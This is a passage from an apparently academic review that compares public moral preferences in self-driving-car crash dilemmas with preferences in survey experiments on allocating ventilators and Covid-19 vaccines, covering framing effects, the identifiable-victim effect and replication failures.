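Particular cases can bring out strong preferences even when respondents have an impartial option. Kara-Yakoubian's (2024) news article, *Pandemic triage scenarios reveal surprising insights into explicit discrimination in moral decision-making*, describes a study by Nico Gradwohl and colleagues. The 2,296 participants could assign one ventilator to one of two patients or let a randomising device decide. The patients differed in a single feature that did not affect their chances of survival. Participants tended to favour younger and healthier patients, parents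 and carers, and people who had done something good, such as registering as organ donors. Sex, ethnicity and occupation had less consistent effects.

Gradwohl and colleagues also checked whether respondents used random draws to hide favouritism. If a patient they disliked already had the ventilator, respondents could call for a draw, which would seem fair but give the other patient a chance. The researchers found very little sign of this. However, people who simply dislike leaving such decisions to chance would also avoid the draw, and so might seem more prejudiced than they are.

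Offering a random draw did not remove the preference for younger patients in this study, whereas most of Bigman and Gray's respondents wanted cars to ignore age. This fits the idea that people give age more weight when deciding whom to save than when deciding whom to kill. But the question here was about particular patients, while the one about cars concerned general rules. Bodenschatz and colleagues also found more support for random choice by a hospital algorithm than by a car.

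### Judging without knowing which patient one will be

In 1971, the philosopher John Rawls proposed that people would choose fair principles for society if they did not know their own place in it, a condition he called a veil of ignorance. Two experiments used this idea to study ventilator decisions at a time when American hospitals feared running out of machines. In the scenario, a 65-year-old arrives first, and staff are preparing to connect this patient to the last ventilator when a 25-year-old arrives. Whoever gets the ventilator will live to 80, and the other patient will die. Participants judged whether it was acceptable for the doctor to give the ventilator to the younger patient.

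Before answering, some participants imagined that they had an even chance of being either patient and said what they would want for themselves. If the older patient gets the ventilator, the participant is equally likely to die at 25 or at 80, an average of 52.5. If the younger patient gets it, the participant is equally likely to die at 65 or at 80, an average of 72.5.

| | Acceptable to treat the younger patient, no exercise | Acceptable after the exercise |
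|---|---|---|
| First experiment (414 people) | 53.2% | 65.8% |
| Second experiment (1,256 people) | 53.0% | 61.2% |

These figures leave out people who failed a comprehension check, and more people failed it among those who did the exercise. Including them reduces the gap from 13 to 9 points in the first experiment and hardly changes it in the second. The difference was largest among participants aged 60 or over. In the second experiment, about a third of those in this age group who did not do the exercise accepted giving the ventilator to the younger patient, compared with 62% of those who did. The age group included only 110 people.

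The researchers interpreted this as a reduction in self-serving bias, because older participants had been the least willing to favour the young. A desire to be consistent may also have contributed. Participants who had just said they would want the younger patient treated might have found it awkward to call the same decision unacceptable.

In earlier work, the researchers used a stricter comparison for a self-driving car that could save nine pedestrians by swerving into a wall and killing its passenger. Some of the 735 participants imagined an equal chance of being each of the ten people, as the veil requires, while the others imagined a nine in ten chance of being the passenger. Both groups had to think about probabilities and other people's positions, but the equal-chance group was more likely to approve of a car that minimises deaths. Veil-of-ignorance reasoning therefore moved judgments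 towards a greater total benefit both on the road and in the hospital. This is some evidence that people think about the two settings in related ways, but it is not evidence that an individual's judgments carry over from one to the other.

### The usual size of framing effects

The Asian disease problem produced a difference of 50 percentage points, but most framing effects on moral judgments are much smaller. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. Valence framing means describing the same thing in positive or negative terms, such as lives saved or lives lost. In experiments that gave each description to a different group, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations. It fell to 0.22 after a correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish studies that find an effect more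 often than studies that don't.

If opinions follow a bell curve and people are evenly divided overall, an effect of 0.50 would mean that about 60% approve under one description and 40% under the other. An effect of 0.22 would mean about 54% and 46%. An effect that small could reverse a close result, but not one as lopsided as the preference for ignoring gender. The estimate covers only positive and negative descriptions, so a new answer option could change the results more.

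The corrected effect is small but did not disappear. According to a post on The Experimental Philosophy Blog, research on framing has held up well, but many findings about priming, in which subtle cues supposedly influence people without their noticing, have failed when other researchers repeated the experiments.

Comparing groups also doesn't show how many individuals would change their minds. If 54 out of 100 people approve under one description and 46 under the other, at least eight would answer differently, but the number could be 30 if 19 switched in one direction and 11 in the other. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong therefore argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that researchers need to test the same people with both descriptions, and they report a study that does so for four kinds of framing effect. Andow adds in *Reliable but not home free?* that a description can change how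 strongly people hold a judgment even when the judgment stays the same. Two surveys could then both show that most people favour the young but give different estimates of how many older lives would outweigh one young life.

### Virtual crashes and real diseases

In *How does the method change what we measure?*, Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019) tested whether presenting a crash more vividly changes people's choices, using two studies at a German university. In the most realistic condition, participants wore a virtual reality headset and sat in a moving car. Two figures appeared out of the fog in separate lanes, and participants had four seconds to decide which to spare. In the simplest condition, participants read words on a desktop screen with no time limit.

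The first study, with 85 people, found little difference. Across all conditions in both studies, participants spared children in about 90% of cases, elderly people in about 10% and women in about 60%. Sütfeld and colleagues concluded that virtual reality and text measure much the same thing in traffic dilemmas, which suggests that the Moral Machine's simple drawings were not a serious weakness.

Their comparison between headset and desktop was inconclusive for age, since the data were compatible with a sizeable difference in either direction. In the second study, with 93 people, participants valued the elderly more in the realistic scenes than in the text. The word "elderly" may draw attention to age because it describes nothing else about a person, or the virtual old people may have looked too young. Some participants said they took longer to distinguish the virtual old people from other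 adults. Preferences about age were also weaker when participants had less than two seconds to respond, perhaps because they made more mistakes.

Earlier experiments with classic dilemmas found large gaps between what people say in a questionnaire and what they do in virtual reality. Sütfeld and colleagues suggest this is because saving more people in those dilemmas meant breaking a rule against killing, whereas traffic dilemmas mostly involve choosing which person to value more and are closer to everyday experience. If so, vividness might matter little when choosing between two new patients but more when deciding whether to take a ventilator from someone who is using it.

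Health surveys can make a question more concrete by naming a real disease. In *Public preferences to trade-off gains in total health for health equality*, Comerford, Tufte-Hewett and Bridger (2023) asked 495 people in the United States and the United Kingdom to choose between health programmes. One would add 1.7 years to the lives of the richest fifth of the population and 1.3 years to the lives of the poorest fifth. In one of the choices, the alternative would add 1.3 years for both groups. This reduces inequality only because the rich gain 0.4 years less, and the poor gain nothing extra. More than a quarter of the participants chose this alternative, which economists call levelling down.

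Levelling down was less common when the programmes treated Covid-19 than when they treated an unnamed condition. Comerford and colleagues think at least some levelling down comes from confusion about an unfamiliar and complicated task, which a real example makes easier to follow. They also considered anger about inequality, but a real pandemic should have made people angrier and levelling down more common. If confusion is part of the cause, an abstract survey could overstate how much health people are willing to give up for equality.

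## Identified patients and statistical groups

Naming a real disease can make a survey question more concrete, and naming a patient might do the same. In 1987, 18-month-old Jessica McClure fell down a well in Texas, and people sent her family more than $700,000 for the rescue. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, point out that the same money could have saved hundreds of children through preventive health care. Psychologists call the greater willingness to help a known person the identifiable-victim effect. It matters here because a crash dilemma shows particular people in danger, whereas a vaccine programme protects people nobody can yet identify.

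### Named, determined and single victims

Jessica differed in several ways from the children whom preventive care might have saved. Donors knew her name and face. She was already in the well, so there was no doubt about who needed help. She was also one child rather than hundreds. Any of these differences could have made people more generous.

Small and Loewenstein call a victim "determined" if the person's identity is already settled, even if the decision-makers don't know who it is. A patient who arrived at a hospital last night is determined, though an ethics committee may not know the patient's name. Someone who will catch flu next winter is undetermined.

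| Person in danger | Named or pictured? | Determined? | One or many? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jessica McClure | Yes | Yes | One |
| Figure in a crash dilemma | Drawn as a type, without a name | Yes | One to five |
| Patient in a typical ventilator survey | Described by traits such as age | Yes | One |
| People whom a vaccine would save | No | No | Usually many |

The people in crash dilemmas are determined, because they are already on the scene and one group is certain to die. But they have no names, and a drawing of an elderly man in the Moral Machine could stand for any elderly man. The people in these dilemmas therefore resemble the patients in most ventilator surveys more than they resemble Jessica or the beneficiaries of a vaccine.

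The two groups in a crash dilemma are also either both identified or both statistical. Respondents never choose between an identified person and a statistical one, so a model fitted to their answers cannot learn how much weight to give that difference.

### Isolating the effect

The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in 1968 that a particular person's death evokes "anxiety and sentiment, guilt and awe, responsibility and religion", but that most of this disappears when the death is statistical.

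In 1997, Karen Jenni and George Loewenstein tested four possible explanations for why people do more to help identified victims than statistical ones. Identified victims are more vivid. They are also certain to suffer without help, while a statistical victim only faces a risk. People usually judge an identified victim's case after the accident or illness has happened, when blame is easier to assign. Finally, an identified victim is a reference group of one, so a rescue saves 100% of the group. Jenni and Loewenstein found strong support only for the last explanation.

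*Numbing or sensitization?*, by Ziano, Xiao and colleagues, illustrates the reference-group effect with an earlier study, which found that people would rather save 4,500 lives out of 11,000 than 4,500 out of 250,000. If this effect is real, it could make crash deaths seem worse than the same number of deaths in an epidemic, whether or not the victims are identified, because everyone in the car's path dies. In the earlier vaccine example, the 200 people whom the doses would save were only 2% of the 80-year-olds who received them.

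Small and Loewenstein doubted that proportions explained everything. They wanted to test identification without revealing anything about the victim, since even a name might make people sympathetic for some other reason. In their laboratory experiment, students received $10 in tokens, and half then lost the money by drawing a card. Each student who kept the money could share it with one of the losers. Some drew the loser's number before deciding how much to give, and others drew it afterwards. Nobody learned who the loser was.

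Students who had already drawn a number gave $3.42 on average, compared with $2.12 among those who had yet to draw. In the first group, 46% gave at least half their money, compared with 19% in the second. However, the researchers assigned whole sessions of students to one version or the other, so an unusually generous session could have affected the result.

They then tested a real charity appeal. In public places around Pittsburgh, 234 people were paid $5 for a survey and read a letter from Habitat for Humanity, which builds homes for families in need. The letter described four families and said either that the charity had already chosen one of them or that it would choose one later. It never revealed which family was chosen. People gave $2.93 on average when the charity had already chosen and $2.33 when it had not. In the first group 69.5% gave something, compared with 56.9% in the second.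 These differences only just reached statistical significance.

In *The "identified victim" effect*, Kogut and Ritov (2005) asked Israeli students how much they would contribute to an expensive treatment for either one sick child or eight. Some students also received the children's names, ages and pictures. These details considerably increased contributions to a single child but made essentially no difference for the group of eight. Students also felt the most distress about the single identified child. In the version of the study that researchers later tried to replicate, the interaction between identification and the number of children accounted for about 6% of the variation in contributions.

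Many people know the effect from a different comparison, reported in *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006). An appeal with a photograph of Rokia, a girl living in poverty in Mali, raised more money than an appeal with statistics about the number of people in need. Rokia was a single person, named, pictured and already chosen as the recipient, so the result cannot show which of these features increased donations.

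### Replications and the size of the effect

In 2016, Lee and Feeley combined 41 results and found an average correlation of only 0.05 between identifying victims and helping them. That is about a tenth of a standard deviation, so if 50% of people would give more than a certain sum to an unidentified victim, about 54% would do so for an identified one. The correlation was 0.10 for a single identified victim and −0.09 for an identified group, which fits Kogut and Ritov's findings. It was 0.07 when the appeal included a picture and 0.01 when it gave only details such as a name or age, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

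Even the average of 0.05 may be too high. Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same studies and found moderate evidence of publication bias. Their corrected estimate was 0.002, and the data were about 15 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one. They also ran a registered replication of the Rokia study, committing to a method before collecting data. According to the *Sympathy and callousness* page of FORRT's online atlas of replications, they found no support for the effect. Identification explained an estimated 0% of the variation in donations, with an upper limit of 0.3%.

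On FORRT's page about Kogut and Ritov's experiment, the atlas also lists a failed replication by Majumder and colleagues (2024). They asked 1,835 Americans how much of an imaginary $5 they would give to one sick child or eight. The average was about $3 in both cases, and names and pictures did not raise it. The $5 limit may have hidden some differences, because many people offered the full amount, but people still offered less when the children had Russian names and nationality. Details about a person can reduce help as well as increase it, as Small and Loewenstein had feared when they left such details out.

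These failures are weak evidence on whether it matters that a victim is determined. Lee and Feeley excluded Small and Loewenstein's experiments because, in their view, the recipients were not victims, and the two replications tested names, pictures and numbers of children. The evidence that determination alone matters still comes mainly from the token game and the Habitat appeal, with effects of about 0.6 and 0.26 standard deviations. The first estimate in a new line of research is often too high, so the true effect is probably smaller than in the token game.

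Evidence that people help one victim more readily than many is also mixed. *Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis of 95 samples with 13,259 people, found a negative relationship between group size and helping, but Majumder and colleagues found no significant difference between helping one child and helping eight. A literature review, *Psychological Mechanisms and Impacts of the Identifiable Victim Effect* (2026), still presents the effect as the cause of people's uneven sympathy. The replications give good reason to doubt this, at least for names and photographs in charity appeals.

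### Naming the patients who need a ventilator

Unlike donors, who decide how much to give, a doctor with one ventilator has to decide who gets it. Ritov and Garcia (2022), in *Ventilator allocations*, tested the effect of identifying patients in this kind of decision with 1,074 people recruited online. Participants imagined being a hospital administrator during the Covid-19 pandemic. An 83-year-old man with severe respiratory failure was on a ventilator, and a 35-year-old man would die unless staff disconnected the older patient and gave the ventilator to the younger one. Some participants read the patients' names, Joshua Frey and Jack Evers, while others read no names. The researchers varied which patient had which name so that any associations with a particular name would cancel out.

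The third study added a version in which both patients arrived at the same time. For the first study, the table shows the share of participants who would move the ventilator to the younger man. For the other two, it shows average ratings on a scale from 1 (definitely against giving it to him) to 7 (definitely in favour).

| | Patients named | Patients unnamed |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1: older man on the ventilator | 42.6% | 55.6% |
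| Study 2: older man on the ventilator | 3.74 | 4.28 |
| Study 3: older man on the ventilator | 3.88 | 4.35 |
| Study 3: both men arrive together | 4.94 | 5.39 |

Names reduced support for the younger patient in every comparison. When Ritov and Garcia converted all the answers to a common measure and combined them, the reduction was 10.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.0 to 17.6. They interpret this as emotion leading people to give less weight to efficiency, which favours the younger man because he would probably gain more years of life. But people may also favour a 35-year-old because he has lived fewer years, and the names could have weakened that motive instead.

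In the third study, names lowered the average rating by about the same amount when the older man was using the ventilator (0.47 points) as when neither man was (0.45 points). This does not support the researchers' expectation that names would matter especially when someone had to take the ventilator away, which they based on people's reluctance to harm a specific person.

Both patients were named, so neither was more identified than the other, unlike in a choice between Jessica and a statistical child. Sympathy for a named person should have helped both men, but naming them helped only the older one. Perhaps the names made each man seem more like a whole person and made his age seem less important.

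Prior use of the ventilator had more than twice the effect of names. Averaged across named and unnamed patients, support for the younger man was about 1.05 points lower when the older man was already connected. Participants also answered different questions in the two versions, rating whether to disconnect someone in one and which patient to connect in the other. Even so, the result fits Kneer and Hannikainen's finding that people are much less willing to withdraw oxygen than to redirect it.

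Study 2 also asked one group to consider the same dilemma as a possible future event. No actual patient was waiting, so the victims were undetermined as well as unnamed. This group's average rating was 4.24, almost the same as the 4.28 for unnamed patients in the present. This comparison is the closest any of these studies comes to testing determination in a rationing decision. It showed no sign of an effect, but the p-value implies a margin of error of about half a point either way, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

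### One patient or a thousand

Doctors usually treat one patient at a time, while medical guidelines apply to groups. In 1990, Donald Redelmeier and Amos Tversky tested whether this difference changes medical decisions when the patients are alike. They gave doctors the same clinical problem, framed as a decision about either one patient or a group of comparable patients. Doctors who considered one patient were more likely to order an extra test and to spend time assessing the patient directly. Redelmeier and Tversky concluded that doctors give more weight to a patient's personal concerns when they think about an individual, and more weight to general effectiveness when they think about a group.

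In another of their scenarios, students considered a blood condition treatment that had a good chance of helping but could also do harm. They were more likely to recommend it for one woman than for many. This is surprising, because people are usually more willing to accept a favourable gamble if they can repeat it. A gambler may refuse a single bet with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100 but accept a hundred such bets, since an overall loss is then very unlikely. Treating many patients spreads risk in a similar way.

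Michael DeKay and colleagues could not reproduce the blood-condition result in 2000, although their sample was large enough to detect it. In a later experiment, 69 doctors and medical students and 99 undergraduates ranked nine flu vaccines, plus the option of no vaccine, for either one patient or 1,000 patients. The vaccines reduced the risk of flu but sometimes caused a reaction twice as bad as the disease. On a scale where 10 was worst, participants ranked no vaccine at about 8.4 on average for one patient and 8.2 for 1,000, and the difference was not significant. The experiment had a 78% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the blood-condition scenario.

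Part of the original difference may have come from wording. People naturally say that one patient has a 60% chance of falling ill, but that 600 out of 1,000 patients will fall ill. In the flu experiment, people who considered 1,000 patients ranked the option of no vaccine significantly worse when they read numbers of patients than when they read percentages. A comparison between a crash dilemma about one person and a policy for a population could similarly confuse the effect of wording with the effect of the number of people involved.

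These experiments mostly concern how to treat patients, not whom to leave untreated. Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2018) studied rationing in *Discrepancy between Health Care Rationing at the Bedside and Policy Level*. They gave 573 students, some of them studying medicine, identical scenarios about whether to provide a treatment. The students decided either at a patient's bedside or as policymakers. They withheld life-saving treatment in 29.3% of bedside decisions and 35.6% of policy decisions. They withheld treatment that only improved quality of life in about 55% of decisions at both levels.

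The six-point gap is small, but the scenarios differed only in the level of the decision. The gap suggests that people are somewhat more willing to let patients go without life-saving care when they set a policy than when they face the patient.

### The likely direction of error

Answers about crashes should overstate how strongly people favour the young when a doctor knows both patients. Respondents in the crash studies judged unnamed types of people, and Ritov and Garcia found that naming the patients reduces support for the younger one by about 11 points. If a model trained on crash answers estimated that 75% of people favour the younger person, and the same reduction applied, the true figure for named patients would be about 64%. The model would still predict the majority correctly. When opinion is more evenly divided, the same shift can reverse the majority, as it did in Ritov and Garcia's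 first study.

A committee writing a ventilator rule in advance chooses between types of patients, such as a typical 35-year-old and a typical 83-year-old, as respondents in crash studies do. This research gives no strong reason to expect identification to make committee members weigh age differently from those respondents, although they may do so for other reasons.

Nobody knows in advance who will die for lack of a vaccine, and there are usually many victims, so people might care less about each death. But this does not necessarily affect who gets the doses first, because all the candidates are statistical. In the earlier example, caring 20% less about statistical lives would lower the planner's weighted totals from 200 and 10 to 160 and 8, and the 80-year-olds would still come first. The discount would matter if a government had to divide money between ventilators for patients already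 in hospital and vaccines that prevent future illness, but crash data would not help it decide.

None of these experiments tested person-level transfer, because nobody answered both crash and ventilator questions.

### Bias or reasonable concern

Ritov and Garcia describe giving the ventilator to the younger man as the rational choice. They recommend that people who do not know the patients make such decisions, and suggest that "impartial computer systems" would also be more likely to choose efficiently. Their experiment shows that a medically irrelevant detail changed people's answers, which is a good reason to distrust at least some of those answers, but it does not show which ones. The names may have distracted people from the years of life at stake, or they may have reminded people that an 83-year-old also has a life to lose.

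If people think identified patients deserve priority, they should favour them when comparing the options directly. Wiss, Andersson and colleagues (2015) tested this in *The influence of identifiability and singularity in moral decision making*. They ran three vaccine-allocation experiments, modelled on trolley dilemmas, in which participants compared the options side by side. Identifying a single recipient had a negative effect or none in two of the three experiments. Wiss and colleagues linked the negative effect to emotional reactance, a tendency to resist an emotional appeal. Identifying a group had a more consistent positive effect, the opposite of the pattern in Kogut and Ritov's study of donations. It is hard to see one settled principle behind such inconsistent results.

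Thinking harder does not simply correct the preference for identified victims either. When Small and colleagues taught some donors that people tend to give more to an identified victim than to statistical ones, those donors gave less to the identified child but no more to the statistical victims. Moche, Gordon-Hecker and colleagues (2022), in *Thinking, good and bad?*, found in Israel and Sweden that deliberation reduced the tendency to give more to one victim than to many. A preference that weakens on reflection looks more like a bias than a principle, but donors who only give less to the identified victim have not made better use of their money.

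The case for giving weight to victims who are already determined is stronger. A follower of Frick's contractualism could even defend the behaviour in the token game, because a loser with a fixed partner stands to gain the whole gift, while each of the others has only a chance of it. A doctor may also owe a patient already in her care something that a policymaker does not owe future patients. That duty could explain the gap that Persson and colleagues found for life-saving treatment, but so could distress, since their participants also found bedside rationing more emotionally burdensome. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations, because people who believe they are failing in a duty would probably feel distressed.

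## What large surveys say about triage and vaccine priority

If moral judgments about crashes carry over at the population level, a public that prefers to spare the young in crashes should also favour them when treatment is scarce. During and after the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers surveyed tens of thousands of people about who should get ventilators and vaccines. Several teams ran conjoint experiments, as the Moral Machine did, so their results can be compared with those from crash dilemmas trait by trait.

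### How researchers asked the questions

*Who Gets the Ventilator?* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2021) collected more than 75,000 decisions from over 5,000 people in 11 countries. Participants chose between two Covid-19 patients who differed in ten characteristics, including age, gender, chance of survival, nationality and criminal record. *Fair allocation of resources in the moral dilemma of triage* (Keßler and Krumpal, 2025) recruited 1,998 people in Europe and North America through an online panel and asked them to imagine sitting on an ethics committee with one ventilator and two patients who would almost certainly die without it. The patients differed in eight characteristics. Each person judged ten pairs, and for the last five they could also choose a lottery.

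The largest survey about vaccines, *Citizens from 13 countries share similar preferences for COVID-19 vaccine allocation priorities* (Duch, Roope and colleagues, 2021), asked 15,536 people to make eight choices each between two possible recipients. The recipients varied in age, occupation, income, risk of catching and spreading the virus, and risk of dying from it. *Public preferences for saving lives versus life-years* (Parra-Mujica, Roope and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of people who would get a vaccine. More than 14,000 people in 12 countries chose between vaccinating one 55-year-old, with about 30 years left to live, and one or more 75-year-olds, with about ten years left each.

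Two other teams asked people to rate criteria rather than choose between patients. In *Which features of patients are morally relevant in ventilator triage?* (2022), Chan, Schaich Borg and colleagues first asked 525 UK residents to list features in their own words. Another 505 then rated 30 of these features from −3 (should count strongly against a patient) to 3 (strongly in favour), with 0 for features that should not count.

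Edmond Awad, who led the Moral Machine study, also led a survey of triage, *Polarized Citizen Preferences for the Ethical Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources* (Awad, Bago and colleagues, 2022). The survey included representative samples of 1,000 people each in Brazil, France, Japan and the United States, plus 7,599 visitors to the Moral Machine website from 20 countries. Participants rated five criteria for allocating ventilators from 0 to 100: chance of recovery, years of life left, quality of life, past help in fighting the virus, and future help in fighting it. They also rated first come, first served and a random lottery, which ignore all five.

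### A trait-by-trait comparison

Keßler and Krumpal report an effect of 28.3 percentage points for a 25-year-old over a 75-year-old, compared with 49 points for age in the Moral Machine. The gap comes mostly from the design. The Moral Machine always set the young against the old, whereas Keßler and Krumpal drew each patient's traits at random. A parent in their experiment therefore faced another parent half the time, and such pairs cannot reveal a preference for parents. Converting their effects to a share of direct choices therefore takes a different formula from the Moral Machine's:

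share choosing the favoured side ≈ 50% + effect

This formula assumes that the effects of different traits can be added together. It implies that people would choose the 25-year-old about 78% of the time, close to the Moral Machine's 74.5%. The table uses this conversion for Keßler and Krumpal's results and for those of Duch and colleagues.

| Trait | Crash dilemmas (Moral Machine) | Ventilators | Vaccines | Comparison |
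|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of lives | 75.5% spare the larger group | No question in the main surveys, which set one patient against another | One 55-year-old counts as much as about 2.5 people aged 75 (Parra-Mujica and colleagues) | Numbers matter for both crashes and vaccines |
| Age | 74.5% spare the younger | 78% choose a patient of 25 over one of 75 (Keßler and Krumpal); only 21% would count being older against a patient (Chan and colleagues) | 60% choose someone over 65 before someone of 25 (Duch and colleagues); two-thirds choose one person of 55 before one of 75 (Parra-Mujica and colleagues) | Agreement when people choose between ventilator patients; conflict in ratings and between vaccine surveys |
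| Sex | 56% spare women | Over 75% say being female should not count (Chan and colleagues) | No question | Little or no preference |
| Social role | 67.5% spare people of higher status | 59% choose a patient with children (Keßler and Krumpal); most would ignore fame or political office (Chan and colleagues) | 70% choose a key worker over someone without a job; poorer people come before richer ones (Duch and colleagues) | Conflict over status; no crash question about having children |
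| Rule-breaking or responsibility | 67.5% spare lawful pedestrians | Average ratings of −0.65 for past violent crime and −0.41 for needless risk of infection (Chan and colleagues) | No question | Same direction, but different kinds of wrongdoing |
| Health or prognosis | 58% spare fit people over large ones; no question about prognosis | 80% choose a patient with an 80% chance of survival over one with 20% (Keßler and Krumpal) | 65% choose someone at high risk of death over someone at the lowest level (Duch and colleagues) | Better health helps a patient get a ventilator but not a vaccine |

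The percentages are only roughly comparable. The Moral Machine's younger characters included children, for example, while Keßler and Krumpal's youngest patient was 25.

### Age and the effect of a dose

Other ventilator surveys also found a preference for younger patients, including a United States survey reported in *General Public Preferences for Allocating Scarce Medical Resources During COVID-19* (Huseynov, Palma and Nayga, 2020). According to Ohio State University's *How people would choose who gets scarce COVID-19 treatment* (2020), age and chance of survival together explained about half of people's decisions in the 11-country study, and the other eight characteristics explained about 6% each. Jin and colleagues found a weaker preference for the young in collectivist cultures such as China, which resembles the Moral Machine's result for the group of countries that included Japan and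 Taiwan.

For vaccines, Duch and colleagues found the opposite preference, with people in nearly every country putting older recipients before 25-year-olds. The exception was China, where people favored younger recipients, perhaps because the Chinese sample was young or because people were wary of giving a new vaccine to the elderly. Countries with a weaker preference for young ventilator patients did not tend to have a stronger preference for old vaccine recipients, so the pattern across countries can differ even between two kinds of allocation decision.

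The reversal for vaccines need not involve a change of principle, because Covid-19 was far more dangerous to older people. Even if the 200 people aged 80 whom the doses saved in the earlier example lived only eight more years each, they would gain 1,600 years in total, compared with about 60 for the one 20-year-old. Goldstein and colleagues showed more generally, using data from the United States, Germany and South Korea, that vaccinating the oldest first can save both the most lives and the most years of life. *Optimal vaccination age varies across countries*, a reply by Pifarré i Arolas, Acosta and Myrskylä (2021), argues, as its title indicates, that the best age to start with is not the same everywhere.

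However, risk may not fully explain the vaccine survey's results. Duch and colleagues described each recipient's risk of death separately from age, and people still favoured older recipients after taking that risk into account. They may have thought older people deserved priority for some other reason. They may also have treated age as further information about risk, since labels such as "moderate" and "high" are imprecise.

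Parra-Mujica and colleagues removed much of this ambiguity by presenting the vaccine as life-saving and stating how many years each person had left. Gavi's *Would you save more lives or more years of life?*, the researchers' summary for the international vaccine alliance, reports that around two-thirds of participants would vaccinate one 55-year-old rather than one 75-year-old, favoring the younger person as people do in crashes. Several researchers worked on both vaccine surveys, so a difference in research teams probably doesn't explain the conflicting results. The surveys also used different ages, but the results are consistent with people choosing based on what a dose will do for each person. A model trained on crash judgments would be more likely to predict the answers to the later survey, because choosing who gets the vaccine there means choosing whose life to save.

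The later survey also measured how strong the preference for the younger person is. Someone who counts only lives would treat one 55-year-old as equal to one 75-year-old. For someone who counts only years of life, that number would be three 75-year-olds, if the younger person has 30 years left and each older person has 10. The average answer across countries was about two and a half, which is closer to counting years than to counting lives.

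### When people say age should not count

The UK ratings seem to contradict the ventilator choices. On average, Chan and colleagues' participants thought being older should count slightly in a patient's favour (0.47). *Who Shall Not Be Treated*, an analysis of survey data from 28 nations, also reports that majorities in most countries reject age, lifestyle and social responsibility as criteria for treatment.

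Part of the explanation is that people could say age should not count, which a forced choice does not allow. The UK participants also seemed reluctant to count anything against a patient. Of the 30 features, 25 had a positive average rating, including obesity and needing the ventilator for a particularly long time, even though long use leaves less ventilator time for others. The order of the ratings is therefore more informative than whether an average is above or below zero. A long life expectancy averaged 1.30, well above the 0.47 for being older, so participants appear to have cared more about the years a patient could gain than about age itself.

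Chan and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their results on disability. Although 43% of participants were neutral and 37% would count a disability in a patient's favour, participants might still choose against a disabled patient if they had to pick one of two people. Keßler and Krumpal, who used forced choices, found no statistically significant penalty for disability and only a 3-point penalty for being overweight.

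### Status and usefulness

The Moral Machine's measure of status combined wealth, occupation and social standing, using characters such as a doctor and a homeless person. Duch and colleagues varied income and occupation separately. Respondents favoured key workers, including teachers and factory workers as well as health workers, but they also favoured people with low incomes, especially in Brazil, Chile, Colombia, India and Uganda. A model that had learned a single weight for high status would correctly put a doctor near the front of the queue for a vaccine, but it would also put a rich person ahead of a poor one, the reverse of what most of these publics wanted.

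Support for giving useful workers priority was weaker when the scarce resource was a ventilator. In the UK, 67% of respondents would favour a patient who caught Covid-19 while caring for others with the disease, but fewer than half would favour other health workers. Awad and colleagues found little support for giving health workers priority in their triage survey. A nurse who needs a ventilator may not recover in time to help during the same emergency, so people could reasonably give usefulness more weight when allocating vaccines.

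Having dependents mattered more consistently. In the UK survey, 57% thought it should count in a patient's favour, and in Keßler and Krumpal's experiment, patients with children had a 9.4-point advantage. The Moral Machine did not vary whether characters had children, so its crash data can't be compared with these results.

### Blame

In triage, the closest equivalent to a jaywalker is a patient who is responsible for catching the virus. Opinion about such patients was divided, with 39% of UK participants saying they would count this responsibility against the patient and 44% saying they would ignore it. Participants were somewhat harsher on someone who caught the virus by taking needless risks. Chan and colleagues note that this is not necessarily punishment, because such a person might be more likely to catch the virus again and so benefit less from treatment.

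Past violent crime had the most negative rating of the 30 features, although it is unrelated to how someone became ill. Non-violent crime averaged −0.03, practically neutral. Participants in the 11-country study also tended to prefer patients who had never committed a crime. A model trained on crossing signals might predict that rule-breakers lose some priority in a hospital, but it could not learn from them that the public treats violent and non-violent crimes differently.

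Keßler and Krumpal found that respondents modestly favoured patients who had behaved responsibly. Vaccinated patients had a 7.7-point advantage over unvaccinated ones, and volunteer work gave a 3.8-point advantage. Both effects were small compared with those of age and survival.

### Prognosis and urgency

Chance of survival had the largest effect in Keßler and Krumpal's experiment, and prognosis was the least controversial criterion in the 20-country survey. The Moral Machine did not include prognosis, so a model based on it could weigh age correctly and still omit the factor that most affects ventilator decisions.

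*Race and resource allocation*, a survey in the United States and the United Kingdom, reports that majorities gave ventilators to patients with a better chance of survival but vaccines to people at higher risk of severe illness. Both choices can save more lives, but a model with only a general weight for good health could not account for both. It would have to learn how much a person's health changes the benefit of each treatment.

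People also care about urgency, which can conflict with prognosis. In the UK survey, 86% thought being about to die without a ventilator should count in a patient's favour. When a patient had a low chance of survival even with a ventilator, 51% counted this against the patient and 28% counted it in the patient's favour. The 28% may have thought the worst-off patient had the strongest claim.

Many people seem to support both saving the most lives and treating the sickest first. In *Preferences for scarce medical resource allocation* (2020), 515 people ranked eight ways of distributing scarce resources and strongly preferred these two. Buckwalter and Peterson (2020) found in *Public attitudes toward allocating scarce resources in the COVID-19 pandemic* that American participants agreed with both utilitarian allocation and priority for the worst off when hospitals first distribute a resource.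 Crash dilemmas, in which every death is certain, do not raise the conflict between these principles.

The surveys gave different results for patients already using the ventilator. Among UK participants, 52% would count this in a patient's favour, in line with the reluctance to withdraw treatment in earlier experiments. In Keßler and Krumpal's survey, it had no effect on participants' choices. The random design may have weakened any effect, since it could produce a pair in which both patients were already on a ventilator, even though only one machine was available.

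### Two camps behind an average

Awad and colleagues examined which combinations of criteria people would accept. They counted a criterion as accepted if a participant rated it above both first come, first served and a lottery. The five criteria allow 32 combinations, from none to all five. In each of the four representative samples, the largest group of participants (23% to 35%) accepted none and the second largest (12% to 23%) accepted all five. These two groups were also the largest among Moral Machine visitors in all 20 countries.

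The researchers chose Brazil, France, Japan and the United States because people there had responded differently to earlier moral dilemmas, including crashes. The main camps on triage were nevertheless the same in all four countries. Political views did not consistently predict which camp people were in. Conservatives were more likely than others to reject triage in the United States but less likely in France.

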